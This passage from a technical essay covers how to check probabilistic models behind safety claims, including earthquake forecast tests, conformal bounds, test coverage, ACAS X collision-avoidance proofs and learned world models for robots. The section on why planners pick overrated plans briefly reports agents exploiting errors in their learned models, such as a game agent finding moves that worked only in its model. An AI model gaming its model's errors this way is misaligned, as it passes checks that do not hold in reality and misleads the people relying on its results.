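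Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe an experiment that tested earthquake models in California. Research groups submitted their code to a testing centre at the Statewide California Earthquake Center (SCEC), which ran it every day without the groups' involvement. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout the experiment. Each midnight, every model forecast the number of earthquakes expected over the next 24 hours in each cell of a map grid, for each 0.1-unit range of magnitude.

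CSEP's standard tests compare different features of the forecasts with what happened:

- The *number test* checks whether the total count of earthquakes falls in the range the forecast makes likely.
- The *spatial test* checks their locations.
- The *magnitude test* checks their sizes.
- The *likelihood test* checks whether the forecast gave the observed earthquakes as high a probability as it should have if it were correct.

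*Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) points out that a model can pass the likelihood test trivially by predicting too many earthquakes. The test rejects a model only when the observed likelihood is lower than expected under the model, and predicting too many earthquakes makes the expected likelihood low. CSEP researchers now compare the observed likelihood with simulations that contain the same number of earthquakes as occurred.

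*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 21 models and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between August 2007 and August 2018.

| Test | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Number, assuming independent earthquakes | 2 |
| Number, allowing for clustering | 20 |
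| Location | 15 |
| Magnitude | about 95% |

The two number tests give such different results because earthquakes are not independent. Dependence between crossings in the same batch also changed the verdict on the robot's model. The first test uses the Poisson distribution, which assumes independence and gives a forecast of 600 earthquakes a standard deviation of about 24. Real earthquakes trigger others, so their totals vary more. The second test uses the negative binomial distribution, which can have a larger variance.

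This correction is sensible, but it makes the 20 passes less impressive. The forecasts gave only expected numbers, so the testers had to supply the spread, and a wider spread makes the test easier to pass. Nine of the models came within 20% of the observed total, which is a plainer measure of success. To support a safety claim about the worst week in a decade, engineers would need a model that gives its own spread, and they would have to test that spread too.

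All the models forecast too few earthquakes on the days when three large earthquakes and one swarm began. This is partly a result of choosing those days, because even a correctly calibrated model that gives a rare event a low probability will always look too low on the days when the event happens. A fair check has to choose days by something known beforehand, such as that a large earthquake has just occurred. The results on days after large earthquakes were mixed. After the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, the forecasts stayed too low for the first two days of the sequence. In the two weeks after the other sequences, more than 80% of the models agreed with the daily counts.

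An earlier experiment shows the value of waiting for new data. In *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) tested 16 hybrid models. Rhoades, a co-author, had previously worked with colleagues to create these hybrids by combining the best existing model with others, using earthquakes from 2006 to 2010 to choose the combinations' constants. Five hybrids did significantly better than the best single model on those earthquakes, even after a statistical penalty for their extra parameters. None did significantly better than it on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2011 to 2020.

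In one of the two test regions, the hybrid models for southern California forecast 44 earthquakes for that decade, but only 13 occurred. That is 4.7 standard deviations below the forecast if earthquakes are independent, and 2.3 below if the variance is taken from earlier decades. The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to the decade being unusually quiet.

In *Pseudo-prospective Evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS Forecasts During the 2019 Ridgecrest Sequence*, Savran, Werner and colleagues tested a model that the US Geological Survey was considering for public forecasts. For each of the eleven weeks after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in California, they compared the real list of aftershocks with 100,000 lists that the model simulated. For the first week, the median simulation had 925 earthquakes, and 95% of simulations had between 751 and 2,482. The real number was 829, within that range, so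 the model passed.

But the real count fell below the model's most likely count in ten of the eleven weeks. A correct model would rarely err so consistently in one direction, and a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the ranks were evenly distributed. Savran and colleagues note that a model can pass in each period and still fail calibration in this way. They also found that the magnitudes varied more than the model allowed and that aftershocks too often struck places where it forecast few. Changing one constant slightly, within the uncertainty of its estimate, affected the magnitude result, so they suggest including that uncertainty in the simulations.

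Forecasts of the most dangerous earthquakes are the hardest to check because so few of these earthquakes occur. SCEC's *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025) observes that most scores give all earthquakes nearly equal weight, although the few largest matter most in practice. A score can give the largest earthquakes more weight, but there are still few of them to test against. The robot's engineers have the same problem with falls. If the model gives a one-in-10,000 chance that someone will fall in front of the robot during a crossing, and the true chance is one in 1,000, there is still a 37% chance of seeing no such fall in 1,000 crossings. Falls have different causes from ordinary blockages, so good calibration for blockages is little evidence of good calibration for falls.

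### Learned world models

A learned world model can produce predictions far more detailed than a list of expected earthquake counts, but its probabilities need the same checks. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review, *Towards Safe World Models*, lists measurements that researchers still need to connect the behaviour of such models with safe operation. It also describes several features of learned models that make good average calibration a weak basis for a safety claim.

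When a planner uses a model's predictions to choose actions, errors can build up over a long simulated run, and a search for the best action tends to pick one whose outcome the model predicts too favourably. Suppose ten routes each carry a 5% risk, and the model's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 1.9%, so a robot that always takes the route with the lowest estimate faces, on average, more than twice the risk the model predicts.

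Many learned models also compress what they observe into an internal state. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting rewards yet differ in something needed to choose a safe action. If the internal state omits the film of water on the floor, the model gives the same forecast whether the floor is wet or dry. That forecast may be calibrated on average, as the constant 10% was, but wrong for both wet and dry floors.

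Models that predict by sampling possible futures have a further limit, even if the sampling is perfect. The set of samples is not itself a calibrated forecast, because it gives no probability to anything beyond its worst member. Suppose a robot simulates 99 stops and the longest is 2.4 m. Resin and colleagues show that the ranking argument from the braking trials applies to samples too, so the next real stop still has a 1% chance of being longer.

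Some systems use one network both to choose actions and to judge them, and Wang and colleagues warn that the shared representations and data create common-mode failure. If the part that plans overlooks a person in 1% of cases, and the part that checks the plan also does so in 1%, the chance that both do is 10⁻⁴ only if their mistakes are independent. Two parts trained on the same images may well overlook the same people, so engineers would have to count joint mistakes to find the actual rate.

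### Recalibration and conformal prediction

When a check fails, engineers can correct the probabilities without rebuilding the model, which is called *recalibration*. For a yes-or-no event, they replace each probability with how often the event happened when the model gave that probability, so 10% becomes 13%. For a quantity, they replace F(x) with R(F(x)), where R(p) is the share of past PIT values at or below p. This flattens the histogram for the past stops. The histogram for new stops will also be approximately flat if they resemble the old ones and there are enough data.

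Recalibration corrects only the average. It would barely change Hamill's forecaster, because its histogram is already nearly flat. It also would not change the constant 10% forecast if people blocked 10% of crossings overall.

*Conformal prediction* gives an exact guarantee from a finite number of trials, whatever the quality of the model. It extends the ranking argument that gave a 1% chance of a weaker stop after 99 trials. For the robot's stopping distance, it works like this:

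1. Set aside n stops that played no part in fitting the model.
2. For each, subtract the predicted distance from the actual distance to get the excess.
3. Sort the excesses from smallest to largest, and take the one at position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For the next stop, add that excess to the model's prediction to get an upper bound.

If the old stops and the next one are exchangeable, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 old stops and α = 5%, k is 95, and the bound holds if the next stop's excess is among the 95 smallest of the 100. The guarantee is the same for a poor model as for a good one, but the poor model's allowance is usually larger.

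The probability is an average over all conditions. If one stop in a hundred is wet, a bound of 2.4 m can hold on every dry stop, fail on every wet one, and still have 99% coverage. The engineers can fix this by calculating a separate bound for wet floors. Nineteen wet stops are enough for a 95% bound, and 99 for a 99% bound.

However, they have to name the condition in advance and have data from it. No method can do this for every exact combination of water, load and temperature without further assumptions, because most combinations will never have occurred before.

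As with the braking trials, the guarantee covers only the next stop. To cover whole shifts, the engineers can record the largest excess in each shift and rank those in the same way. After 99 shifts, there is a 99% probability that no stop in the next shift will have an excess larger than the largest recorded. Each shift then counts as only one trial, and the next shift must still be exchangeable with the ones before it.

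## How much of the operating regime has been tested

Ninety-nine recorded shifts are a poor guide to a shift in a colder building or with heavier loads, because such a shift is not exchangeable with the earlier ones. To judge how far their evidence reaches, engineers have to compare two sets of conditions. The *operating regime* is the set in which the robot will work and for which its makers claim the guarantee. The *validation domain* is the set in which somebody has compared the model with data. They can be related in three ways:

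- The validation domain contains the whole regime. This is the usual case in engineering, for example with a new bracket made of familiar steel for familiar loads.
- They overlap. Designers of a probe for another planet's atmosphere can reproduce some of the conditions of entry on Earth, but not all of them.
- They lie apart. Nobody can watch a nuclear waste repository for ten thousand years before filling it.

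Any claim about conditions outside the validation domain is an extrapolation. Structural errors, such as omitting friction from the simple machine model, do the most harm in extrapolation.

Tests can cover the full range of every factor and still leave some combinations outside the validation domain. The NAFEMS reference entry *validation domain* defines this domain as the region spanned by the test points. Suppose the robot makes three test stops: empty on a dry floor, fully loaded on a dry floor, and empty on a wet floor. On a chart of load against water, these points form a triangle. A fully loaded stop on a wet floor lies outside it, although the tests included both a full load and a wet floor.

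### Writing the regime down

Developers of automated vehicles describe the regime in an *operational design domain*, a list of the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. It covers such things as types of road, speeds, weather, light and other traffic. One for the robot might read:

- Floor: sealed concrete, dry or damp, sloping by no more than 2 mm per metre
- Load: 0 to 100 kg
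- Air temperature: 5 to 35°C
- Speed: up to 1.84 m/s
- People: adults on foot

Staff or sensors must be able to check each entry. They can't check "damp" until someone states how much water may be on the floor or, better, how slippery the floor may be.

It is also safer to list the permitted conditions than the forbidden ones. If the list names only forbidden surfaces, plastic film on the floor is inside the regime until somebody thinks to add it. A list of permitted surfaces excludes anything unlisted, although it will sometimes stop the robot for no good reason.

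### Counting what the tests cover

In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask whether a set of tests covers the input domain sufficiently, but they don't define "sufficiently" numerically. Engineers have several measures to choose from.

| Measure | What engineers count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | Cells that contain at least one test | Differences within a cell |
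| Combinations of two or three factors | Pairs or triples of levels that occur together in some test | Problems that need more factors at once |
| Distance to the nearest test | The largest gap between any condition in the regime and the closest test | Abrupt changes inside the gap |
| Share of expected use | The fraction of expected stops that resemble a tested one | Rare conditions, however dangerous |

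Suppose six factors describe a stop (speed, load, slope, temperature, water and brake wear) and engineers divide each into ten levels. The grid has 10⁶ cells. At one stop a minute, testing each cell once would take almost two years without a break.

Covering every *pair* of levels takes far fewer tests. There are 15 pairs of factors with 100 combinations each, or 1,500 in all, and one test covers 15 of them, so at least 100 tests are necessary. A simple construction does it with 121:

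1. Add a dummy eleventh level to each factor, because the method needs a prime number. Number the levels 0 to 10 and the factors 0 to 5.
2. For every i and j from 0 to 10, run one test in which factor k takes the level given by the remainder of i + jk after division by 11.
3. Wherever the dummy level appears, use any real level instead.

The levels of any two factors determine i and j, so every pair of levels occurs in exactly one test before the dummies are replaced and in at least one afterwards.

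But there are 20,000 combinations of three levels, and 121 tests can include at most 2,420 of them, about 12%. If the robot skids only when it has a heavy load, standing water and worn brakes together, these tests will probably miss it. Covering all 20,000 takes at least 1,000 tests, and a similar construction does it in 1,331.

In six dimensions, coverage also looks poor when measured by distance to the nearest test. Wherever engineers place 121 tests, some condition in the regime will differ from every one of them by at least 22% of the full range in at least one factor, because boxes extending less than that in each direction around the tests have too little total volume to fill the regime. The measure also depends on how many degrees of temperature count as equal to a kilogram of load.

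Share of expected use can be high even when a rare condition is untested. If one stop in a hundred is wet, a programme of entirely dry tests can score 99%. The measure is still useful alongside the others, because a grid gives equal weight to cells the robot enters daily and cells it will never enter.

None of these measures can detect a factor that is missing from the list, so even a very large number of cells would be worth little if the wrong factors defined them. Ashmore and colleagues also want tests to use factors that matter where the system operates. For an automated car, they consider changes in the weather more meaningful than changes in image contrast.

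### What licenses a claim between tests

Suppose engineers test the brakes at loads of 0, 10, 20 kg and so on up to 100 kg. To conclude anything about 45 kg, they need an assumption about how quickly braking can change with load. A *Lipschitz bound* provides one:

|b(w) − b(w′)| ≤ L |w − w′|

Here b(w) is the braking rate at load w, and L is the most that rate can change per kilogram. Every load is within 5 kg of a tested one, so if L is 0.02 m/s² per kg, the braking rate at any load differs from the rate at the nearest tested load by at most 0.1 m/s². If the instrument error is at most 0.05 m/s², readings of at least 1.15 m/s² at two neighbouring tested loads would show that the robot achieves 1 m/s² at every load between them.

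Physics can sometimes supply L. If the brakes apply a constant 200 newtons to a robot of 100 kg, then

b(w) = 200 / (100 + w)

which is 2 m/s² with no load and 1 m/s² with 100 kg. The curve is steepest at zero load, where it falls by exactly 0.02 per kg. The formula also justifies a stronger claim. Braking only weakens as the load grows, so a single test at 100 kg gives a lower limit for all lighter loads, and the tests in between serve to check the formula.

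Test results alone cannot determine L. The steepest slope between neighbouring tests gives only a lower bound on L, because braking may dip and recover between those tests.

With more factors, the allowances add up. If each of six factors may change braking by 0.1 between a test and an untested condition, the total allowance is 0.6, which is too large to be useful when the margin is a few hundredths. To bring the total back to 0.1, engineers would have to cut the spacing between tests to a sixth in every factor, which requires roughly 6⁶, or 46,656, times as many tests.

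The bound does not hold across a threshold. Suppose that on a wet floor in the loading bay, braking changes by only 0.01 m/s² per degree between 12°C and 2°C. At that rate, braking would be at most 0.03 m/s² lower at −1°C than at 2°C. But at −1°C the water is frozen, so the robot may barely brake at all. Aquaplaning, which featured in the runway accident, also starts abruptly, once a tyre moves fast enough for the water to lift it. Engineers who know about a threshold can divide the regime there and find a separate bound for each side. More closely spaced tests would help them locate it, but would not prove that there are no others.

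Analysts often interpolate the model's error rather than the measured quantity. As NAFEMS describes the practice, they run the model at the untested point and assume that its error there is similar to its error at neighbouring test points. This usually works better because, if the model captures the main trend, its error changes more slowly than the measured quantity does. The assumption can still fail where the physics changes, for instance where smooth flow becomes turbulent.

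Knowledge of where a model holds tends to come from outside the data. In *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties*, Jaiswal, Shen and colleagues (2025) simulated the first second of a ball's fall with strong air resistance, then fitted a model without air resistance. Given the true value of gravity, the model overestimates the ball's speed by about 1% after a tenth of a second, but after a full second it predicts 9.8 m/s when the true speed is 4.8 m/s. As with the simple machine, recovering the true value of gravity required a discrepancy term with a realistic prior. Here the researchers based the prior on one qualitative judgement, that the model is more reliable early in the fall than late, which they could make because they knew about air resistance.

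### Situations nobody listed

Engineers cannot list the situations they have failed to imagine, but they can estimate how often such situations will occur. Suppose they record 1,000 situations that the robot meets at work and sort them into kinds, such as a blocked aisle or a dropped box. Twelve kinds occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next situation will be of an unseen kind is

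n₁ / n = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n the number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

This also follows from exchangeability. If every order of the 1,000 observations is equally likely, each observation is equally likely to have come last. The last one was of a new kind only if no other observation was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 1,000. The chance that the last observation was new is therefore 12 in 1,000, and the chance for the next one is almost the same.

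Twelve is a small count, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2%. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort things into kinds. If they call everything in the aisle an "obstacle", few kinds will occur only once and the estimate will drop towards zero, even though the robot's surroundings are the same. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are.

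Recording more situations may reduce the figure quickly or hardly at all. For example, surprises might make up 1% of situations in each of two warehouses. In one, they come from 10 kinds, each with a probability of one in a thousand. In the other, they come from 10,000 kinds, each with a probability of one in a million. The engineers record 10,000 situations in each warehouse and fix the robot's response to every surprise they see. In the first warehouse, they will almost certainly have fixed all 10 kinds. In the second, they will have fixed about 100, and the rate of unfamiliar surprises will have fallen only from 1% to 0.99%.

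Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has warned that surprises on public roads may have a *heavy tail* like the second warehouse's. If so, a developer can fix surprises as they turn up for years without making the car much safer. The Good–Turing estimate at least shows the difference between the two warehouses. After 10,000 observations, the second would have about 99 kinds of surprise seen once, and the first would probably have none.

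### Radar records behind a collision-avoidance system

In one case from aviation, the regime, the data and the proofs are all public. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, which large commercial aircraft must carry worldwide. Both systems advise pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. They are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

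Developers test such systems on millions of simulated encounters, which they draw from a statistical *encounter model*. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, built one at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory from the records of more than 120 American radars. The records run from December 2007 to August 2008 and cover about 24 million flight hours. The model is for pairs of aircraft that both carry transponders, at least one of them normally in contact with air traffic control. Filtering left fewer than a tenth of the candidate encounters:

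| Stage | Encounters left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from a coarse filter | 5,156,995 |
| After stricter checks of proximity and data quality | 943,386 |
| After removing pairs in which both aircraft used the general code for visual flight | 599,794 |
| After removing special-use airspace (51,984), formation flights (125,003) and parallel approaches (10,940) | 411,867 |

Most of these exclusions are reasonable, since pilots in formation fly close together on purpose, and Lincoln Laboratory made separate models for some other kinds of traffic. The model also leaves out encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground and those involving three or more aircraft. The data contain few unmanned aircraft, if any, and no traffic from the autumn. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* now lists some models for unmanned aircraft.

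Even inside its regime, the model covers far more than the encounters on record. It describes each encounter with sixteen variables, such as speeds, turn rates and miss distances, each divided into two to twelve bins. That gives about 450 billion possible combinations, of which the radar data can cover fewer than one in a million. Kochenderfer and colleagues dealt with this by letting each variable in an encounter's starting conditions depend directly on at most five others. Like the Lipschitz bound for the brakes, that assumption is the basis for claims about combinations that nobody has observed.

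Some of the remaining combinations still have few or no encounters. The layer from 10,000 to 18,000 feet has 27,293 encounters in the "other" class of airspace, but only 12 in Class C and none in Class D, which are both controlled airspace. The researchers added one to every count so that no combination would have zero probability, and Class D's probability of 1 in 28,208 in that layer comes entirely from that added count.

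To validate the model, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared 10,000 simulated encounters with the radar record on features that were not variables in the model. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 11.42% of simulated encounters and 12.46% of real ones. Encounters with a very slow approach, which are known to make TCAS less effective, made up 0.56% of the simulated set and 0.34% of the real one. They took the similarity as a sign of realism. But both differences are more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, and the model produces slow approaches about two thirds more often than the radar record shows. That error probably makes the tests harder for TCAS. A more serious limit is that the comparison used the same radar data as the fitting, so it could not test the model against the traffic that the filters had removed.

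The 1,000-foot cut-off exists because TCAS does not issue avoidance instructions below that height. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The US accident investigator, NTSB, reports in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but its altitude limits prevented it from giving the crew instructions to avoid the helicopter. An encounter model that starts at 1,000 feet cannot be used to test the effect of lowering those limits. NTSB (2026) simulated the helicopter with a version of ACAS X for rotorcraft, which is still in development, and found that the system cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half.

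### What the proofs about ACAS X assumed

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, took a different approach and proved when an advisory is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in a compact form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is the condition that an advisory will keep the aircraft apart if the pilot follows it indefinitely. In each round, the system issues a new advisory that satisfies L or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration (acc), and both aircraft move. The star means any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that the conclusion, no near collision, holds after every possible run.

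The proof rests on assumptions about people and aircraft:

- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight and keeps a constant vertical speed.
- The pilot begins to comply within a set delay, 5 seconds for most advisories and 3 for strengthened ones.
- The pilot then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more, or a third for strengthened advisories, until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.

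A pilot in level flight who is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and responds after 10 seconds instead of 5 ends up 125 feet lower than the proof requires. That is more than the 100 feet that separates a near collision from a miss.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of scores, so Jeannin and colleagues also checked a development version of that table against their conditions. Checking all 648 billion combinations in it took ten computers about eight days. When they required each first advisory to be safe on its own, about 15 billion combinations failed although a safe alternative existed. When they allowed a later correction, between 32 and 899 million failed, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. In one real flaw, an instruction not to climb led to a near collision that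 the original path would have avoided. The ACAS X team had found the same flaw by simulation and was correcting it.

Even complete coverage of the table does not cover all flight conditions. Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and they give no guarantee between the stored points. Interpolating between those points is risky because ACAS X issues whichever advisory has the highest score, so the advice can switch abruptly from "climb" to "descend" even though the scores change smoothly.

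*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the assumption of straight flight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre, even unhelpfully, and proves that the pilot always has a way to avoid the intruder. The proof still requires a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. Someone therefore has to check that limit against the aircraft that share the airspace.

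The assumption about pilots looks weaker. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) simulated TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X with uncertainty in sensor readings and pilot behaviour. Conventional estimates of the probability of a near collision were often too low, more so for ACAS X. Pilots who did not respond to an advisory contributed far more to the remaining risk than the choice between the two systems did, and the proofs do not cover those pilots.

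## Testing under one policy, relying on the model under another

How well tests cover a robot's expected use depends partly on its policy, which determines where it drives and how fast, and so which situations it meets. A new policy can make a well-tested model unreliable even if nothing in the warehouse changes.

Suppose the tests ran under a cautious policy that went through the loading bay on 1% of trips. The floor there is often wet, and the model's prediction is wrong on 20% of those trips and right on all others. Its measured error rate is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%. A new policy saves time by going through the bay on half of all trips, so the error rate in use is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. With each trip counted as one step, the (1 − ε)ⁿ guarantee over 20 trips falls from 96% to 12%.

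A short calculation gives the general rule. Let d_old(s, a) be the share of test time in which the robot was in state s and took action a, d_new(s, a) the share under the new policy, and e(s, a) the model's error rate there. Then

error in use = Σ d_new e = Σ (d_new / d_old) d_old e ≤ C × measured error

where C is the largest value of d_new / d_old. In the example C is 50, and 50 × 0.2% is exactly 10%, because every error lies where the ratio is largest. If the test policy never entered the bay, C is infinite and the measured error gives no bound at all. The same is true if the robot drives down familiar aisles at a speed that nobody tested.

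The visits that matter are those in the real warehouse, which a wrong model may also predict wrongly. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive an exact identity for a policy π:

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = average of b over real visits / (1 − γ)

J(π) is the policy's real value, or expected total reward, and Ĵ(π) is the value the model predicts. The term b is the model's error on a single step, including its effect on predicted later rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.

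### Why planners pick overrated plans

A planner tends to pick options that its model scores too highly, as in the earlier example of ten equally risky routes, and the bias grows with the number of options. Suppose it scores 100 equally good plans, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5σ, so the chosen plan looks about 2.5σ better than it is, even though the individual scores are unbiased. With a million plans, the figure is 4.9σ. Smith and Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

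Searching can still be worthwhile. If the plans' true values also vary with standard deviation σ, the best-looking of 100 is on average 1.8σ better than a typical plan, but it looks 3.5σ better. New real trials of the chosen plan give an unbiased estimate of its value, because the choice didn't depend on their errors.

Errors in learned models are usually correlated, so a search can find a whole region where the model is wrong. Researchers have written about controllers exploiting errors in their models since the 1990s. In a 2018 example, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game whose monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, but these did not work in the real game.

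Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that some exploitation is nearly unavoidable. They call a model exploitable if it gives one policy a higher value than another when the other has the higher value in reality. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies have equal value in the model or in reality. Some small change to a policy must otherwise raise its value in the model and lower it in reality, so restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not help.

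The theorem counts even trivial reversals, so it doesn't show that exploitation will be dangerous. A second result limits the size. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's total variation error is at most δ, then model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each way as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

For a horizon of 100 steps, where the best possible total is 100, a δ of 10⁻⁴ gives an ε of about 1. With a δ of 0.01, the formula allows an ε of 100, which is as large as the best possible total, so it rules nothing out.

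Ariq and Ahmad's experiments show that a model can rank existing policies well and still be a bad guide to improving them. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running "cheetah" and a walker, and scored them in a learned model. The model correctly ranked about 98% of the pairs of cheetah policies and 90% of the pairs of walker policies. The researchers then tuned ten policies per task for another 500 steps against the fixed model. Average returns in the original simulator fell by 22 and 28 points, but the model predicted drops of only 5 and 17. One policy's return fell from 329 to 150 while the model's estimate rose from 372 to 373.

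The model failed to predict much of the damage, but this was not the classic form of exploitation, because predicted returns did not rise on average. The optimiser's curse appeared in only one of the two tasks. Choosing from 32 policies instead of 8 nearly doubled the average gap between the chosen policy and the best one for the walker, but reduced it for the cheetah.

### Learned simulators compared with real trials

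Real trials are slow, so developers increasingly test robot policies inside learned video models. The policy receives a predicted camera image, chooses an action, and receives the next predicted image. An early study, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), found that such a model preserved the ranking of policies but did not reliably show realistic contact with objects.

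In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) ran more than 1,600 real trials to check a model built on the video generator Veo. The trials tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. For one version, the team also changed the background, added small or large toys as distractions, or swapped the object to be handled. Predicted and real success across these four changes had a correlation of 0.86. The model's videos lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

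*PlayWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) report similar or higher correlations for robots that handle objects, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) does so for cars.

| Study | Policies compared | Correlation with real trials | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | A range of designs and tasks | 0.88 | Only 20 real trials per policy |
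| *ProWorld* | 3, on 4 tasks | 0.95 | Very few policies |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6, in 90 sessions each | 0.98 | The model received each policy's actions, so the policy never reacted to predicted images |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | 6 | −0.88 for hazardous lane changes, −0.84 for late braking | Xiaomi says the rankings match but does not explain the minus signs |

A high correlation between predicted and actual failure rates is useful for choosing between policies, but a safety guarantee requires the failure rate itself. Suppose three policies fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of trials, and a model predicts 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. The correlation is 1, but each prediction is a tenth of the actual rate.

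The direction of the error also varies, so no single correction would fix both overestimates and underestimates. The Veo model was too pessimistic, but both models in a small real-robot comparison in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy. *GroundedDream* (2026) warns that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can stay too optimistic when a policy strays from them. In its tests against a conventional simulator, two other models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points.

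*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven learned models could show when a policy would start to fail. The researchers used a conventional simulator as the reference and made small changes to the position, angle or size of an object. In one case, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the models understated the size of the change. The share is high partly because the researchers looked for conditions where the reference result changed sharply, and an inaccurate model will usually understate changes chosen that way. But repeat runs of the reference simulator reproduced the changes almost exactly, so chance does not explain the models' errors.

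The policies in these studies also fail often. The best policy that Zhang and colleagues ran on a real humanoid robot succeeded 78% of the time. Agreement about such common failures is weak evidence about a failure expected once in 10,000 trials.

These models seem more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out, because a false alarm wastes a real trial, while a missed danger remains in the system. The Gemini Robotics Team used its model to search edited scenes for unsafe behaviour. In one scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and in another it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team then reproduced both behaviours with real props.

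### Predicting an outcome and causing it

A model can fit every past record and still be wrong about what an action causes. Suppose human operators used to set the robot's speed and usually slowed it in crowded aisles. The logs cover 2,000 crossings and record the number of near misses.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded aisle | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Quiet aisle | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
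| All crossings | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Driving slowly halves the risk in both kinds of aisle. But if nobody recorded the crowding, a model fitted to the bottom row will predict more than twice as much risk for slow crossings as for fast ones. It will stay well calibrated on new logs as long as the operators choose speeds in the same way. A planner that uses this model to minimize risk will always drive fast, with a predicted near-miss rate of 3.8%. Half the crossings are crowded, so the real rate will be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. Driving slowly every time would reduce it to 5.5%.

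Crowding is a *confounder*, something that affects both the action and the outcome. The logs show P(near miss | fast), the risk on crossings where operators chose to drive fast. The planner needs P(near miss | do(fast)), the risk when it makes the robot drive fast whatever the conditions. If the engineers recorded crowding, and nothing else influenced both speed and risk, they can calculate the second from the logs:

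P(near miss | do(fast)) = Σ P(near miss | fast, z) P(z)

where z is either "crowded" or "quiet". If they did not record it, more logs of the same kind will not help.

The engineers can separate the effect of speed from that of crowding by choosing the speed at random at each crossing. With 1,000 crossings at each speed, they should see about 55 near misses at the slow speed and 110 at the fast one, a difference of more than four standard errors. Half the crowded crossings would then be fast, so they should use dummies instead of people or compare two speeds that are both known to be safe. They could also stage the same crossing repeatedly at each speed, changing nothing else.

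### People who adapt

An experiment lasting a week may still miss what people learn over a year. Suppose staff at first step in front of the robot on one crossing in a thousand, but do so on one in a hundred once they have learned to expect it to stop. If the brakes fail to stop it in time once in 10,000 such encounters, collisions rise from 0.1 to 1 per million crossings, even though the robot brakes as well as before. Collisions with automated cars would rise in the same way if other drivers grew bolder around them.

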